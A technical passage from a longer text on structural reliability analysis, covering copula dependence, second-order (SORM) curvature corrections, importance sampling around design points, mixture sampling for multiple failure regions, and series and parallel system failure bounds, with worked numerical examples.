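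| Threshold for each load | Gaussian copula | Gumbel copula |
|---|---|---|
| Exceeded once in 10 | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| Exceeded once in 100 | 0.13 | 0.42 |
| Exceeded once in 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.41 |

For any correlation below 1, the dependence fades under the Gaussian copula as the thresholds rise. It levels off at about 0.41 under the Gumbel copula. At the highest threshold, the two loads are almost eight times as likely to be extreme together under the Gumbel copula as under the Gaussian, although the marginal distributions and the rank correlation are identical. An engineer who uses Nataf where the Gumbel copula is correct will badly underestimate the probability of a failure that occurs only when both loads are extreme.

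It is harder to say how often this happens in practice. Meinen and Steenbergen, citing earlier studies, state that the Gaussian copula misrepresents many engineering problems and leads to significant errors. *Towards reliability evaluation involving correlated multivariates under incomplete probability information* more cautiously calls it inappropriate in some cases, and proposes building the joint distribution from two-variable copulas, which can differ from pair to pair. OpenTURNS's *Rosenblatt Transformation* notes that the transformation needs no special assumption about the copula, but the user still has to supply a copula.

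### What the data must supply

If the joint distribution is continuous and correct, the change of variables is exact, so the failure set has the same probability before and after the transformation.

If the distribution is wrong, the transformation reproduces the error just as exactly. The normal and Gumbel loads for the beam have the same mean and standard deviation, but their failure probabilities differ by a factor of five. Choosing between them requires data that are scarce. The Gumbel beam's design point has a load of 150. If the loads are yearly maxima, this load is exceeded about once in 100 years under the Gumbel distribution and about once in 1,100 under the normal. A 50-year record would contain no load above 150 with probability 0.60 under the Gumbel distribution and 0.96 under the normal. The absence of such a load is therefore only weak evidence about which distribution is correct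 in the region that contributes most to the failure probability. This is one reason calculated probabilities need not match real failure rates.

Establishing dependence takes even more data. In the copula comparison, both loads exceed their one-in-100 thresholds together about once in 770 observations under the Gaussian copula and once in 240 under the Gumbel copula, and few structures have records that long.

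Der Kiureghian and Liu's framework can work with moments, bounds, marginal distributions or partial joint distributions, and they required it to be consistent, invariant, operable and simple. These properties are good reasons for engineers to adopt a common convention, which lets them compare designs on equal terms, but they are not evidence that the loads on a particular structure follow the distribution the convention selects.

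## Correcting for the curvature of the failure boundary

The second-order reliability method, SORM, multiplies the FORM probability Φ(−β) by a factor that depends on how the boundary curves at the design point.

### Deriving the correction

The first step is to rotate the axes so that the last one lies along α. In the new coordinates v₁, …, vₙ, vₙ = α·u measures distance in the importance direction, and the others measure position in the tangent plane. Rotation does not change the standard normal density, so the new coordinates are still independent standard normal variables. The design point has vₙ = β and all other coordinates zero.

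The second step expands G around the design point. G is zero there and its gradient points back towards the origin, so

G ≈ −‖∇G‖(vₙ − β) + ½ Σ Hᵢⱼvᵢvⱼ,

where Hᵢⱼ are the second derivatives of G in the tangent plane (part of the Hessian matrix) and i and j run from 1 to n − 1. The full expansion also contains terms in (vₙ − β)² and (vₙ − β)vᵢ. Tong, Vanden-Eijnden and Stadler (2020), in *Extreme event probability estimation using PDE-constrained optimization and large deviation theory*, show that one can drop these terms when β is large, because the density then falls much faster along α than across it.

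Setting G to zero and turning the tangent axes to the eigenvectors of H/‖∇G‖ removes the cross terms. The boundary becomes a paraboloid,

vₙ = β + ½(κ₁v₁² + … + κₙ₋₁vₙ₋₁²),

where the principal curvatures κᵢ are the eigenvalues of H/‖∇G‖. A positive κᵢ means that the boundary curves away from the origin, which makes failure rarer, and a negative κᵢ means that it curves towards the origin.

The last step computes the probability. Let q be the half-sum in the equation above. For given v₁, …, vₙ₋₁, the system fails if vₙ is at least β + q, which has probability Φ(−β − q). For large β this is close to Φ(−β)exp(−βq). The average of exp(−½βκv²) over a standard normal v is (1 + βκ)^(−1/2), and each direction contributes one such factor. The result is the formula that Breitung published in 1984:

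p ≈ Φ(−β) ∏ (1 + βκᵢ)^(−1/2), with the product running from i = 1 to n − 1.

FORM gives a failure probability of 0.00135 for the system that fails when u₁ + 0.1u₂² ≥ 3. The boundary has a single curvature of −0.2, so the correction factor is (1 − 0.6)^(−1/2) = 1.58. The corrected probability is 0.00213, within half a per cent of the exact value.

### The limit in which the formula is exact

Breitung's result is asymptotic, with a relative error that vanishes as β grows, provided that the whole boundary is enlarged about the origin. Each κᵢ then shrinks in proportion to 1/β, so the products βκᵢ and the correction factor stay constant. FORM omits this factor, so its relative error does not vanish, however rare failure becomes.

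A test on electricity networks shows both effects. *Computing Rare Probabilities of Voltage Collapse* (2026) estimates the probability that random loads leave a network without a stable operating state. In a two-node network with two uncertain loads, reducing their variance enlarges the boundary in standard normal space. The reference probabilities come from plain Monte Carlo in the first three rows and from importance sampling in the last two.

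| β | Reference probability | FORM error | Second-order error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.78 | 0.25 | −14.7% | −6.2% |
| 1.18 | 0.14 | −12.1% | −3.5% |
| 1.78 | 0.042 | −11.0% | −2.2% |
| 2.68 | 0.0041 | −9.8% | −0.8% |
| 4.95 | 0.00000040 | −8.7% | +0.4% |

The boundary curves towards the origin, and the correction factor is 1.10 in every row. FORM's error accordingly settles near 9 per cent.

The results for a five-node network with six uncertain loads are less regular. For reference probabilities below 0.001, the largest error fell from 12.8 per cent with FORM to 4.9 per cent with the second-order formula. However, the second-order error jumped between almost zero and its maximum instead of shrinking steadily. Each reference probability came from only 3,000 importance samples, so sampling noise may explain much of this irregularity. The second-order estimate took 0.33 seconds, compared with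 11.1 seconds for importance sampling.

### When the factor becomes infinite

If κ = −1/β in any direction, 1 + βκ is zero and Breitung's formula gives an infinite probability. A boundary with this curvature follows the circle of radius β around the origin, so moving a short way along it does not increase the distance from the origin, and the density does not fall off as the derivation requires. For example, if a system fails whenever u lies more than 3 from the origin, then β = 3 and every curvature is −1/3.

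If κ is below −1/β, the boundary passes inside the circle of radius β around the origin. Some failure points are then closer to the origin than the supposed design point, so the search stopped in the wrong place. Tong and colleagues exclude both this case and κ = −1/β by assuming that every 1 + βκᵢ is positive.

Breitung's formula can lose accuracy before it becomes singular. *Response surface single loop reliability-based design optimization with higher-order reliability assessment* (2021) notes that this happens at small to moderate β. It also cites earlier findings that common SORM formulas can fail when curvatures are negative or very uneven, and when there are many variables.

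### Other formulas for the same paraboloid

Hohenbichler and Rackwitz replaced β in the product by ψ = φ(β)/Φ(−β), where φ is the standard normal density:

p ≈ Φ(−β) ∏ (1 + ψκᵢ)^(−1/2).

For β = 3, ψ is 3.28. It is the exact rate at which the logarithm of Φ(−β) falls as β increases. Breitung's formula uses β instead, which the rate approaches when β is large. Because the rate rises with β, the new formula never underestimates the failure probability for the paraboloid. With positive curvatures it gives a lower value than Breitung's formula and is therefore more accurate. With negative curvatures it gives a higher value, which can be less accurate. For the example with κ = −0.2, it gives 0.0023, about 8 per cent too high.

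Tvedt calculated the probability of the paraboloid exactly. One form of his result is

p = (1/2πi) ∫ exp(s²/2 − βs) ∏ (1 + κᵢs)^(−1/2) ds/s,

where i in front of the integral is the imaginary unit. The path of integration runs parallel to the imaginary axis and crosses the positive real axis at a point where every 1 + κᵢs is positive. If it crosses at s = β, the leading term of the integral for large β is Breitung's formula. The crossing point can also be smaller, so the integral still works when κ = −1/β. For β = 3 and a single curvature of −1/3 it gives 0.0034, about two and a half times the FORM probability. "Exact" here refers to the paraboloid, and the real boundary may depart from it away from the design point.

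### How curvature accumulates

A small curvature has little effect on the failure probability if the boundary curves in only one direction, but a large effect if it curves in many. The table shows the factor by which each formula multiplies the FORM probability when β = 3 and κ = 0.1 in every curved direction.

| Curved directions | Breitung | Hohenbichler and Rackwitz | Exact for the paraboloid |
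|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 0.000002 | 0.0000007 | 0.000000003 |

With a hundred curved directions, FORM overestimates the failure probability by a factor of several hundred million. Breitung's formula removes most of this error, but its result is still about 750 times too high.

This happens because the design point no longer represents the typical failure. Each vᵢ² averages 1, so at a typical position in the tangent plane the boundary lies ½ × 0.1 × 100 = 5 units beyond the plane. Most failures have a vₙ of about 6 and tangential coordinates somewhat smaller than usual, and they lie about 10 units from the origin instead of 3. Breitung's result still holds in the limit, but with βκ fixed at 0.3, β would have to reach nearly 30 for the formula's error to fall to 10 per cent, and the failure probability would then be too small to have any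 practical meaning.

The effects of negative curvatures also accumulate. According to Breitung's formula, ten directions with κ = −0.1 multiply the probability by about 6. Curvatures of opposite sign partly cancel, so a correction factor near 1 does not prove that the boundary is flat. The important quantity is therefore the number of strongly curved directions.

### The cost of the curvatures

The three formulas use the same curvatures and differ only in arithmetic that takes a computer almost no time. Computing the Hessian takes much longer, and *Integration of Local and Global Surrogates for Failure Probability Estimation* (Gaymann, Cardenas and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason SORM usually requires more computation than FORM. If only values of g are available, estimating the second derivatives in the tangent plane by forward differences takes (n − 1)(n + 2)/2 evaluations beyond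 those FORM has already used, which is 54 for ten inputs and 5,049 for a hundred.

Der Kiureghian, Lin and Hwang avoided the Hessian in 1987 by fitting a paraboloid to points on the boundary. They found one boundary point on each side of the design point along each tangent axis, usually between 1 and 3 units away, and fitted a separate half-parabola to each. This requires 2(n − 1) points for n inputs. If finding each point takes three evaluations of g, the total is again 54 for ten inputs but only 594 for a hundred.

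Fitting over a distance also reduces the effect of numerical noise in g, which second differences amplify. But the fitting points lie only on the chosen axes, so the result can change if the engineer rotates the axes within the tangent plane.

### The link with large deviations theory

Large deviations theory describes how fast the probabilities of rare events decay. The rate function assigns each outcome a value, and the smallest value in a rare set determines the decay. For standard normal variables the rate function is ½‖u‖², so its minimum over the failure set is at the point closest to the origin, which is the design point. Physicists and large deviations researchers call this point the instanton.

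In its basic form, the theory gives only the logarithm of the probability:

ln p ≈ −β²/2.

For the beam with β = 3, this gives an estimate for p of exp(−4.5) = 0.011, about eight times the true value. A more accurate estimate also needs the prefactor, which multiplies the exponential. For large β, Φ(−β) approaches exp(−β²/2)/(β√(2π)), so FORM includes the factor 1/(β√(2π)) and the curvature product supplies the rest of the prefactor. Tong and colleagues show that the estimate with the full prefactor is asymptotically exact if the design point is unique and g is sufficiently smooth, and that FORM alone is generally not.

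The voltage-collapse study also identifies its first-order formula with FORM, and its second-order formula has the same product as SORM. The large deviations approach also applies to loads that follow a mixture of normal distributions, for which the largest second-order error was 5.3 per cent in the two-node network and 6.8 per cent in the five-node network.

For other distributions, the instanton may differ from the most probable failure point in the original variables. Tong and colleagues give the example of exponential inputs, whose rate function contains terms that the logarithm of the density lacks. Transforming the inputs to standard normal space first avoids this problem, because the two points coincide there.

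### Very many dimensions

SORM can still be useful for large models if only a few directions curve strongly, unlike in the example with a hundred equally curved directions. A direction with κᵢ close to zero contributes a factor close to 1, so one can compute the largest eigenvalues and ignore the rest. Iterative algorithms for this need only the product of the Hessian with selected vectors, so the computer never has to build the full matrix.

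Tong and colleagues tested the approach on a one-dimensional model of the 2011 tsunami off Japan. The random inputs were the slips of 20 patches of a fault below the sea floor, and the event was that the average wave height near the shore exceeded a chosen threshold. About five eigenvalues were enough to correct for the curvature. The largest corresponded to βκ of about −0.5, which by itself raises the FORM probability by about 40 per cent.

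FORM gave lower probabilities than 100,000 plain Monte Carlo runs, while SORM gave probabilities close to the Monte Carlo estimates. Those runs could usefully estimate probabilities only down to about 10⁻⁴. For rarer waves, SORM agreed with importance sampling around the design point, down to about 10⁻¹⁴. SORM and importance sampling relied on the same design point, so their agreement supports the curvature correction but does not rule out a second, distant failure region that both missed.

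When the random input is a noise signal that varies continuously in time, the design point is an entire noise history, and the number of dimensions grows without limit as the time step shrinks. *Scalable Methods for Computing Sharp Extreme Event Probabilities in Infinite-Dimensional Stochastic Systems* (2023) treats noise whose strength does not depend on the state of the system. In this case, the curvature product becomes a Fredholm determinant, an infinite product that converges because the eigenvalues have a finite sum. A fixed number of leading eigenvalues is enough to approximate the determinant, however fine the time step.

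Using only the largest eigenvalues fails when the strength of the noise depends on the state. *Scalability of the second-order reliability method for stochastic differential equations* (Schorlepp and Grafke, 2025) demonstrates this with a predator-prey model. The eigenvalues shrink only like 1, ½, ⅓ and so on, a series whose sum grows without limit. Breitung's product still gave a probability of 0.000185, within the Monte Carlo interval of 0.000156 to 0.000232, but only when it included every eigenvalue. The number of eigenvalues grows with the number of time steps, which makes the calculation infeasible for large systems.

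Even very small eigenvalues can matter together. In a simpler example, Schorlepp and Grafke calculate the prefactor of an expected value instead of a failure probability. The continuous-time Hessian has a single nonzero eigenvalue, which alone gives a prefactor of 0.58, but the correct value is 0.41. Dividing time into steps produces many eigenvalues close to zero, and their combined effect accounts for the missing factor.

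As a remedy, they modify the product before truncating it. With μᵢ = −βκᵢ, they replace each factor 1 − μᵢ in the determinant with (1 − μᵢ)exp(μᵢ), which is about 1 − μᵢ²/2 for small μᵢ. The modified product converges if the squares of the eigenvalues have a finite sum, and separate terms correct for the added exponentials.

A test of the corrected formula modeled a pollutant carried by a randomly fluctuating flow, on a grid of 128 by 128 points with 1,024 time steps. The search for the design point involved about 520,000 unknowns, but 200 eigenvalues were enough for the determinant. At two noise strengths, the resulting probabilities matched direct simulations with about 500,000 and 1,000,000 runs.

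Schorlepp and Grafke conclude that high dimension alone is not an obstacle to SORM. Their theory assumes a single design point, and they warn that the estimate can be inaccurate when the failure region has a complicated shape. For such cases they recommend using SORM before sampling. Hohenbichler and Rackwitz had already used importance sampling to improve FORM and SORM estimates. Breitung returned to this combination in *SORM, Design Points, Subset Simulation, and Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (2021), arguing that the design points explain why a system fails and the samples correct the probability estimate.

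## Why sampling is centred on the design point

FORM approximates the failure boundary with a plane and SORM with a paraboloid, so both are wrong to the extent that the real boundary differs from those shapes. Importance sampling around the design point removes this error because it evaluates the limit-state function g itself.

### The estimator and why it is unbiased

The engineer draws N points from a normal density h with mean u* and variance 1 in every direction. A point that fails receives the weight

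w(u) = φ(u)/φ(u − u*) = exp(−u·u* + β²/2),

and a safe point counts as zero. The estimate of p is the average over all N points.

For the beam, this means drawing both R and S around 138.4, with their usual standard deviations of 12 and 16. A draw of R = 130 and S = 142 is a failure at u = (−2.5, 2.625), where u·u* is 10.8, so the weight is exp(−10.8 + 4.5) = 0.0018. Half of the sampled beams fail, compared with one in 740 under plain Monte Carlo.

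To find the average of the estimate over many repetitions, multiply the weight by the density that produced the points and integrate over the failure set:

E[p̂] = ∫ [φ(u)/h(u)] h(u) du = ∫ φ(u) du = p.

The sampling density h cancels in the expectation, so the estimate of p is unbiased. It is also unbiased with any other centre c, for which the weight is exp(−u·c + ‖c‖²/2). The only requirement is that h is positive wherever the system fails, and a normal density is positive everywhere.

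A badly placed centre increases the number of samples needed. Suppose the search for the beam's design point stops at R = S = 148, one standard deviation too far along the boundary. Reaching a relative error of 10 per cent then takes about 1,090 samples instead of 340. For a flat boundary, an error of length e along the boundary multiplies the second moment of the weights by exp(e²), so small errors in many inputs can together greatly increase the number of samples needed.

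More computation does not reduce FORM's error. For a system that fails when u₁ + 0.1u₂² ≥ 3, FORM gives a failure probability of 0.00135, which is 36 per cent below the true value of 0.00213. Importance sampling centred on the same design point, (3, 0), gives estimates that average 0.00213. Its error is about 10 per cent with 1,000 samples and 1 per cent with 100,000, while plain Monte Carlo needs 47,000 samples to reach a 10 per cent error.

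### The variance for a flat boundary

The ideal sampling density is the density of the inputs given that the system has failed, φ(u)/p on the failure set and zero elsewhere. Every sample would then have the weight p, so one would be enough. Sadowsky (1996) points out in *On Monte Carlo Estimation of Large Deviations Probabilities* that this is not practical because calculating the weight requires knowing p. But the ideal density is highest at u*, so a normal density centred there approximates it where failures are most likely.

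How good the imitation is depends on the second moment of the weights. If the boundary is flat, both failure and weight depend only on t = α·u, so the second moment is

∫ φ(t) exp(−βt + β²/2) dt, taken from t = β to infinity.

Completing the square gives φ(t) exp(−βt) = φ(t + β) exp(β²/2), and the integral becomes

exp(β²) Φ(−2β).

The squared coefficient of variation of the estimate is therefore

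δ² = [exp(β²) Φ(−2β)/Φ(−β)² − 1]/N.

For the beam, the second moment is 0.0000080 and the squared probability is 0.0000018, a ratio of 4.39. A coefficient of variation of 0.10 therefore requires (4.39 − 1)/0.10², or about 340 samples. The number of inputs does not appear in the formula.

| β | Failure probability | Plain Monte Carlo samples for 10% error | Design-point samples for 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|
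| 2 | 0.023 | 4,300 | 230 |
| 3 | 0.00135 | 74,000 | 340 |
| 4 | 0.000032 | 3.2 million | 450 |
| 5 | 0.00000029 | 350 million | 570 |

For large β, the ratio of the second moment to the squared probability approaches β√(π/2), or about 1.25β. For plain Monte Carlo it is 1/p, which grows exponentially with β². Moving the centre slightly past the boundary would lower the ratio further, but for the beam this saves only about five samples in 340.

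Narrowing the sampling density is riskier. Suppose its standard deviation is s in some direction along the boundary, and let v be the position in that direction. The integrand of the second moment then contains the factor exp(−v² + v²/(2s²)). If s is 1/√2 (about 0.71) or less, this factor does not decrease as v grows, so the variance is infinite, although the estimate remains unbiased.

Huang, El Hami and Radi (2016), in *Overview of Structural Reliability Analysis Methods*, tested the method on a nonlinear function of seven normal inputs. Plain Monte Carlo with 100 million samples gave a failure probability of 0.00034. FORM's estimate was about 5 per cent too low, and SORM's agreed with the Monte Carlo result. Sampling at the design point needed fewer samples than plain Monte Carlo to give an accurate answer. This is a favourable case because the boundary was evidently close to flat. The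 review also warns that the method may fail when g is highly nonlinear or the search has several local minima.

### The variants

Shinozuka described an early sampling density in *Basic Analysis of Structural Safety* (1983). Song points out in *Topics in Structural Reliability*, a set of lecture notes from Seoul National University, that this density is zero over part of the failure set. Failures there are never sampled, so the estimate is biased low.

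*An efficient sampling method for probability of failure calculation* (Harbitz, 1986) instead samples only outside the sphere of radius β around the origin, because no failure lies inside it. In Song's description of the procedure, one draws a random direction, then a squared distance from the chi-square distribution restricted to values above β². Every failing sample has the same weight, the probability of falling outside the sphere. For the beam, this probability is exp(−4.5) = 0.011, and about 720 samples give a 10 per cent error.

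That is twice as many as sampling at the design point requires, but Harbitz's method samples in every direction and cannot give any sample a huge weight. However, with ten inputs and β = 3, 53 per cent of the probability lies outside the sphere, so the method needs about 39,000 samples. It also misses failures inside the sphere if the search for the design point returned too large a β. Vořechovský excludes the inside of the sphere too, along with the region so far out that its probability is negligible.

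Bourgund and Bucher's procedure, also from 1986, is called ISPUD (importance sampling procedure using design points). Engineers still use it in commercial software. Ansys' *Importance Sampling Using the Design Point (ISPUD)* describes a version that moves the mean of the original inputs to the design point and keeps their distribution types, variances and correlations. Ansys' *Importance Sampling Procedure Using the Design Points (ISPUD)* describes the shift in standard normal space, with one sampling density for each failure region. The two versions are the same when the inputs are normal, as in the beam example, but differ when the inputs are skewed. For skewed inputs, the simple exponential weight applies only in standard normal space.

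*Important sampling in high dimensions* cites Schuëller and Stix's 1987 critical appraisal of methods for calculating failure probabilities and Engelund and Rackwitz's 1993 benchmark of importance sampling. Melchers's 1989 paper on structural systems is the usual reference for using a normal density with unit variance centred at u*. In *A brief explanation of importance sampling*, nophibiton credits Melchers with this approach and lists its steps: run FORM, sample around its design point, transform each sample back to physical units, evaluate g, and average the weights.

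To refine SORM by sampling, as Hohenbichler and Rackwitz did, one can draw only the position v in the tangent plane, from a normal density with variance 1/(1 + βκᵢ) in each principal direction. From each position the engineer searches parallel to α for the real boundary, at distance b(v) from the parallel plane through the origin. If there is one crossing per line, then

p = p_SORM × the average of [Φ(−b(v))/Φ(−β)] exp(½β Σκᵢvᵢ²),

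where p_SORM is Breitung's estimate. Each term is close to 1 when the boundary is close to the paraboloid. For u₁ + 0.1u₂² ≥ 3 the average is 0.996, and about 100 draws determine it to within 1 per cent, where ordinary design-point sampling took 100,000. The price is a short search, and so several evaluations of g, for every draw.

### When one centre is enough

The formula exp(β²)Φ(−2β) applies to a flat boundary. For a failure set of any shape, the second moment is exp(β²) times the probability of the set shifted by u*. This shift moves −u*, the mirror image of the design point, to the origin. If d is the distance from −u* to the nearest failure point, the second moment therefore decays roughly like exp(β² − d²/2) as the whole boundary is enlarged.

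The squared probability decays like exp(−β²), so the estimator's second moment decays at the same rate only if d = 2β. This means that no failure point can lie inside the sphere of radius 2β around −u*. This is Sadowsky's general condition for efficiency, applied to standard normal inputs. He calls a sampling scheme efficient if the number of samples needed for a given relative error does not grow exponentially as failure becomes rarer.

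The curved example narrowly misses the condition, because its failure point (2, √10) is 5.92 from (−3, 0) and the required distance is 6. Enlarging the boundary gives the ratio of second moment to squared probability an extra factor of about exp(β²/18). This factor is only 1.6 at β = 3 and 7.4 at β = 6, so a scheme can fail the asymptotic test and still be usable at the probabilities engineers care about.

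A low variance is also not quite enough, because in practice the engineer does not know the variance and estimates it from the same samples to decide when to stop. The reliability of that estimate depends on the fourth moment of the weights, and Sadowsky warns that a scheme can have a low variance and still be highly unstable. A flat boundary poses little danger. With 340 samples for the beam, the estimated second moment is accurate to about 14 per cent.

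A shifted density is efficient for higher moments only if the failure set stays outside larger spheres, all touching u*. As the order of the moment increases, these spheres approach the half-space on the near side of the tangent plane at u*. Sadowsky proves that, for well-behaved failure sets, one shifted density is efficient for every moment exactly when the whole set lies on or beyond this plane. Any convex failure set meets this condition. The design point is then called a dominating point.

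### A missed failure region

Suppose a component fails when a single standard normal input rises to 3 or falls to −3.2, perhaps because it can break in tension or in compression. The true failure probability is 0.00135 + 0.00069 = 0.00204. The search finds the design point at 3, and the engineer samples around it.

A sample reaches the other region with probability 0.0000000003. Almost every run of 340 samples therefore contains no samples from that region and produces an estimate near 0.00135, which is a third too low, with an apparent coefficient of variation of 10 per cent. Using 34,000 samples reduces the apparent coefficient of variation to 1 per cent but leaves the estimate just as low.

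The estimator is still unbiased. In about one in ten million such runs, a sample lands in the missed region, where the average weight is 2.4 million, and the estimated failure probability is about 7,200. These rare overestimates and the millions of runs that are too low average to exactly 0.00204. The true variance is so large that a coefficient of variation of 10 per cent would take some 80 billion samples, against 49,000 for plain Monte Carlo.

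Glasserman and Wang (1997) proved in *Counterexamples in importance sampling for large deviations probabilities* that sampling densities recommended by large deviations theory can perform poorly. In their examples, the variance may shrink more slowly than that of a naive estimator, grow as the event becomes rarer, or be infinite. In all of these examples, the rare event can occur in more than one way.

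The two-sided component shows the first two of these effects. Let the second region begin r times as far from the origin as the first, in the opposite direction. If r is below 2.41, the variance grows as failure becomes rarer. If r is between 2.41 and 2.73, the variance shrinks, but more slowly than for plain Monte Carlo. The second region lies outside the sphere around −u* only when r is at least 3, so a region that adds almost nothing to the failure probability can still greatly increase the variance.

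Song's lecture notes give an example of an estimate that looks precise but is too low. The failure boundary is a parabola with small ripples, and plain Monte Carlo gives a failure probability of 0.00307. Song fitted the sampling densities by the cross-entropy method, which uses trial samples to move a density towards the ideal one. A single normal density gave 0.00109 with a coefficient of variation of 3 per cent, while a mixture of normal densities gave 0.00305. If the single density had settled on one arm of the parabola, that would explain the low estimate.

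Such an error is hard to detect from the output. Ansys's ISPUD tool can be set to stop once the estimated coefficient of variation falls below a chosen threshold. If the engineer had given it only the first design point of the two-sided component, it would normally stop after a few hundred samples and return the wrong answer.

### Mixtures over several design points

The remedy is to sample around every important point. The engineer chooses points a₁, …, aₘ, gives each a share πᵢ of the samples, and draws from

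h(u) = Σ πᵢ φ(u − aᵢ), with π₁ + … + πₘ = 1.

A failing sample has weight φ(u)/h(u), where h is the density of the whole mixture, regardless of which component produced the sample. One component is centred in the compression region, so h is large there and points in that region no longer receive weights in the millions.

Sadowsky and Bucklew worked out the corresponding condition for efficiency in 1990. The points must form a dominating set, meaning that every failure point lies beyond the tangent plane of at least one of them. (The plane through aᵢ is perpendicular to the line from the origin to aᵢ.) For normal inputs the reason is short. Beyond the i-th plane, h is at least πᵢφ(u − aᵢ), so that part of the failure set adds at most

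(1/πᵢ) exp(βᵢ²) Φ(−2βᵢ)

to the second moment, where βᵢ is the distance of aᵢ from the origin. Each such term is the flat-boundary result divided by the component's share. The sum keeps pace with the squared probability, apart from factors that grow only slowly. For the component that fails at 3 and −3.2, equal shares bring the requirement down from 80 billion samples to at most 390.

*Efficient Importance Sampling for Monte Carlo Evaluation of Exceedance Probabilities* (Chan and Lai, 2007) shows that mixtures also deal with the difficulty that Glasserman and Wang raised. In a system with five components and a failure probability of 0.0078, reaching a 3 per cent error took about 5,000 runs with Song's fitted mixture, including the trial runs, and 150,000 with plain Monte Carlo.

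*Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021) argues for covering the whole dominating set, because a sampler that aims only at the most probable failure point can draw samples that overshoot it and land elsewhere with large weights. But the set can be large. A boundary that bends towards the origin may need many points, and the parabola u₁ + 0.1u₂² = 3 needs infinitely many, because any finite selection leaves failure points close to (3, 0) uncovered. A single centre still worked well for this parabola at β = 3.

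*Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) argues that variance is too strict a standard for rare-event simulation. In its example, the dominating points are in the ratio 1 to −2, so with β = 3, failure occurs above 3 and below −6. Sampling only around 3 is not asymptotically efficient, and by the variance criterion, a 10 per cent error takes about 600 million samples. But the region below −6 has a probability of one in a billion, less than a millionth of the total failure probability, and a sample lands there about once in 10¹⁹ draws. Ignoring that region therefore still gives an accurate estimate in almost every run.

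That argument is sound for −6 but badly wrong for −3.2, where the variance is just as alarming but the missed region contains a third of the failures. Telling the two cases apart requires at least a bound on the probability of the missed region.

Adding a component centred on the origin gives some protection without that knowledge, and Song lists it as a response to multiple design points. If this component receives a tenth of the samples, h is never below a tenth of φ, and no weight can exceed 10. For the two-sided component with the second design point missing, reaching a 10 per cent error then takes about 170,000 samples. This is more than plain Monte Carlo needs, but the number is finite and predictable. The added component also helps reveal the missed region, because its samples occasionally fall there.

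Lorek, Nowak and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures*, first search for failure regions, then fit a mixture under constraints that keep the estimator's variance finite. They note that finite variance does not guarantee a stable estimate with a fixed number of samples. For the two-sided component, for example, a normal density with unit variance centred at 3 is useless even though the estimator's variance is finite. Because efficient densities are hard to construct, Choi and Glynn (2025), in *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations*, study how estimators behave when the density is not optimal.

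### Known inputs and complete coverage

All these results assume that the input distribution is correct. If the beam's load follows a Gumbel distribution but the engineer assumes a normal one, more samples will not correct the estimate, although its apparent error will shrink towards zero. The engineer also cannot safely reuse the old samples by putting the Gumbel density into the weights, because the Gumbel tail falls more slowly than the normal density that produced the samples, and the variance would be infinite. The engineer has to transform the inputs again and find the new design point.

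The efficiency guarantees also assume that someone has found all the dominating points. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2022) state both assumptions in *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors*. Their inputs are normal or a mixture of normals, and their algorithm searches for dominating points until the points cover the whole failure set. This is possible because their predictors are piecewise linear and fully known. When a structural simulation returns only values of g, an optimisation algorithm usually supplies the points, and the samples drawn around them cannot prove that none are missing.

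## Failure in several modes and over time

The component that can break in tension or in compression has two failure modes. A real structure may have hundreds, and it also has to survive for years. Having many failure modes and having to survive over time lead to the same mathematical problem, because a structure survives a period only if it survives every instant in it.

### Series and parallel systems

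Suppose a structure has m failure modes with probabilities p₁, …, pₘ. A series system fails if any mode occurs, as a chain fails when any link breaks. A parallel system fails only if all the modes occur, as when several ropes hold a weight that any one of them could carry. More complicated systems combine the two and fail when every component in at least one critical group, called a cut set, fails.

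If the engineer knows the individual probabilities but not how the modes depend on one another, the failure probability p of a series system satisfies

max pᵢ ≤ p ≤ p₁ + … + pₘ.

For a parallel system of rarely failing components, the system's failure probability p lies between 0 and the smallest component failure probability pᵢ. Cornell proposed such simple bounds in *Bounds on the Reliability of Structural Systems* (1967) because the exact calculation was extremely difficult even with a complete probability model. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) constructs joint distributions that attain both limits, which proves that the individual probabilities alone cannot give tighter bounds.

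Even a modest number of failure modes can make a structure much more likely to fail than any one of its members. Ditlevsen and Madsen analyse a truss with 13 bars that fails if any bar yields. If each bar has a reliability index β of 4 and the bars' strengths have a correlation of 0.5, their formulas give the truss a failure probability between 11.4 and 12.9 times that of one bar, so its β is about 3.4. Thoft-Christensen, in *System Reliability*, accepts that checking individual members may be enough for some structures, but if the truss is checked this way, meeting a target for the whole truss requires a stricter target for each bar.

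### Correlation between modes

In FORM, a mode with reliability index βᵢ and importance direction αᵢ occurs when Yᵢ = αᵢ·U is at least βᵢ. The inputs in U are independent with variance 1, so the correlation between two modes is the inner product of their importance directions:

ρᵢⱼ = αᵢ·αⱼ.

For example, take two beams with independent resistances under the same load. Each has β = 3, and the load has an importance factor of 0.5 in each mode. With the inputs in the order first resistance, second resistance, load, the directions are

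α₁ = (−0.707, 0, 0.707) and α₂ = (0, −0.707, 0.707).

Only the load contributes to the inner product, which is 0.5. The probability that both beams fail is

P(F₁ and F₂) = Φ(−3)² + ∫ φ₂(−3, −3; r) dr, taken from r = 0 to r = 0.5,

where φ₂ is again the density of two standard normal variables with correlation r. This gives 0.000082. The probability that at least one beam fails is 2 × 0.00135 − 0.000082 = 0.00262.

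| Correlation | Both beams fail (parallel system) | At least one fails (series system) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0000018 | 0.00270 |
| 0.5 | 0.000082 | 0.00262 |
| 1 | 0.00135 | 0.00135 |

Assuming independence would overestimate the series system's failure probability by 3 per cent, but underestimate the parallel system's by a factor of 45. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* proves that the errors have these directions for any two positively correlated failures. It also points out that designers add redundancy to prevent the joint failure, whose probability they would underestimate by assuming independence.

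The joint design point, the point closest to the origin at which both beams fail, shows why. It is (−1.41, −1.41, 2.83), at a distance of 3.46. When one beam fails, its resistance and the load typically contribute equally, at 2.12 standard deviations each. When both fail, the main cause is an unusually high load, and a second beam gives little protection against that.

### Ditlevsen's bounds

With three or more modes, the pairwise probabilities no longer determine the failure probability of a series system, but they narrow its range considerably. Ditlevsen published the standard bounds in 1979. To derive them, number the modes and assign each failure of the system to the lowest-numbered mode that occurs. These cases are mutually exclusive, so

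p = p₁ + Σ P(Fᵢ occurs and no earlier mode does), with the sum running from i = 2 to m.

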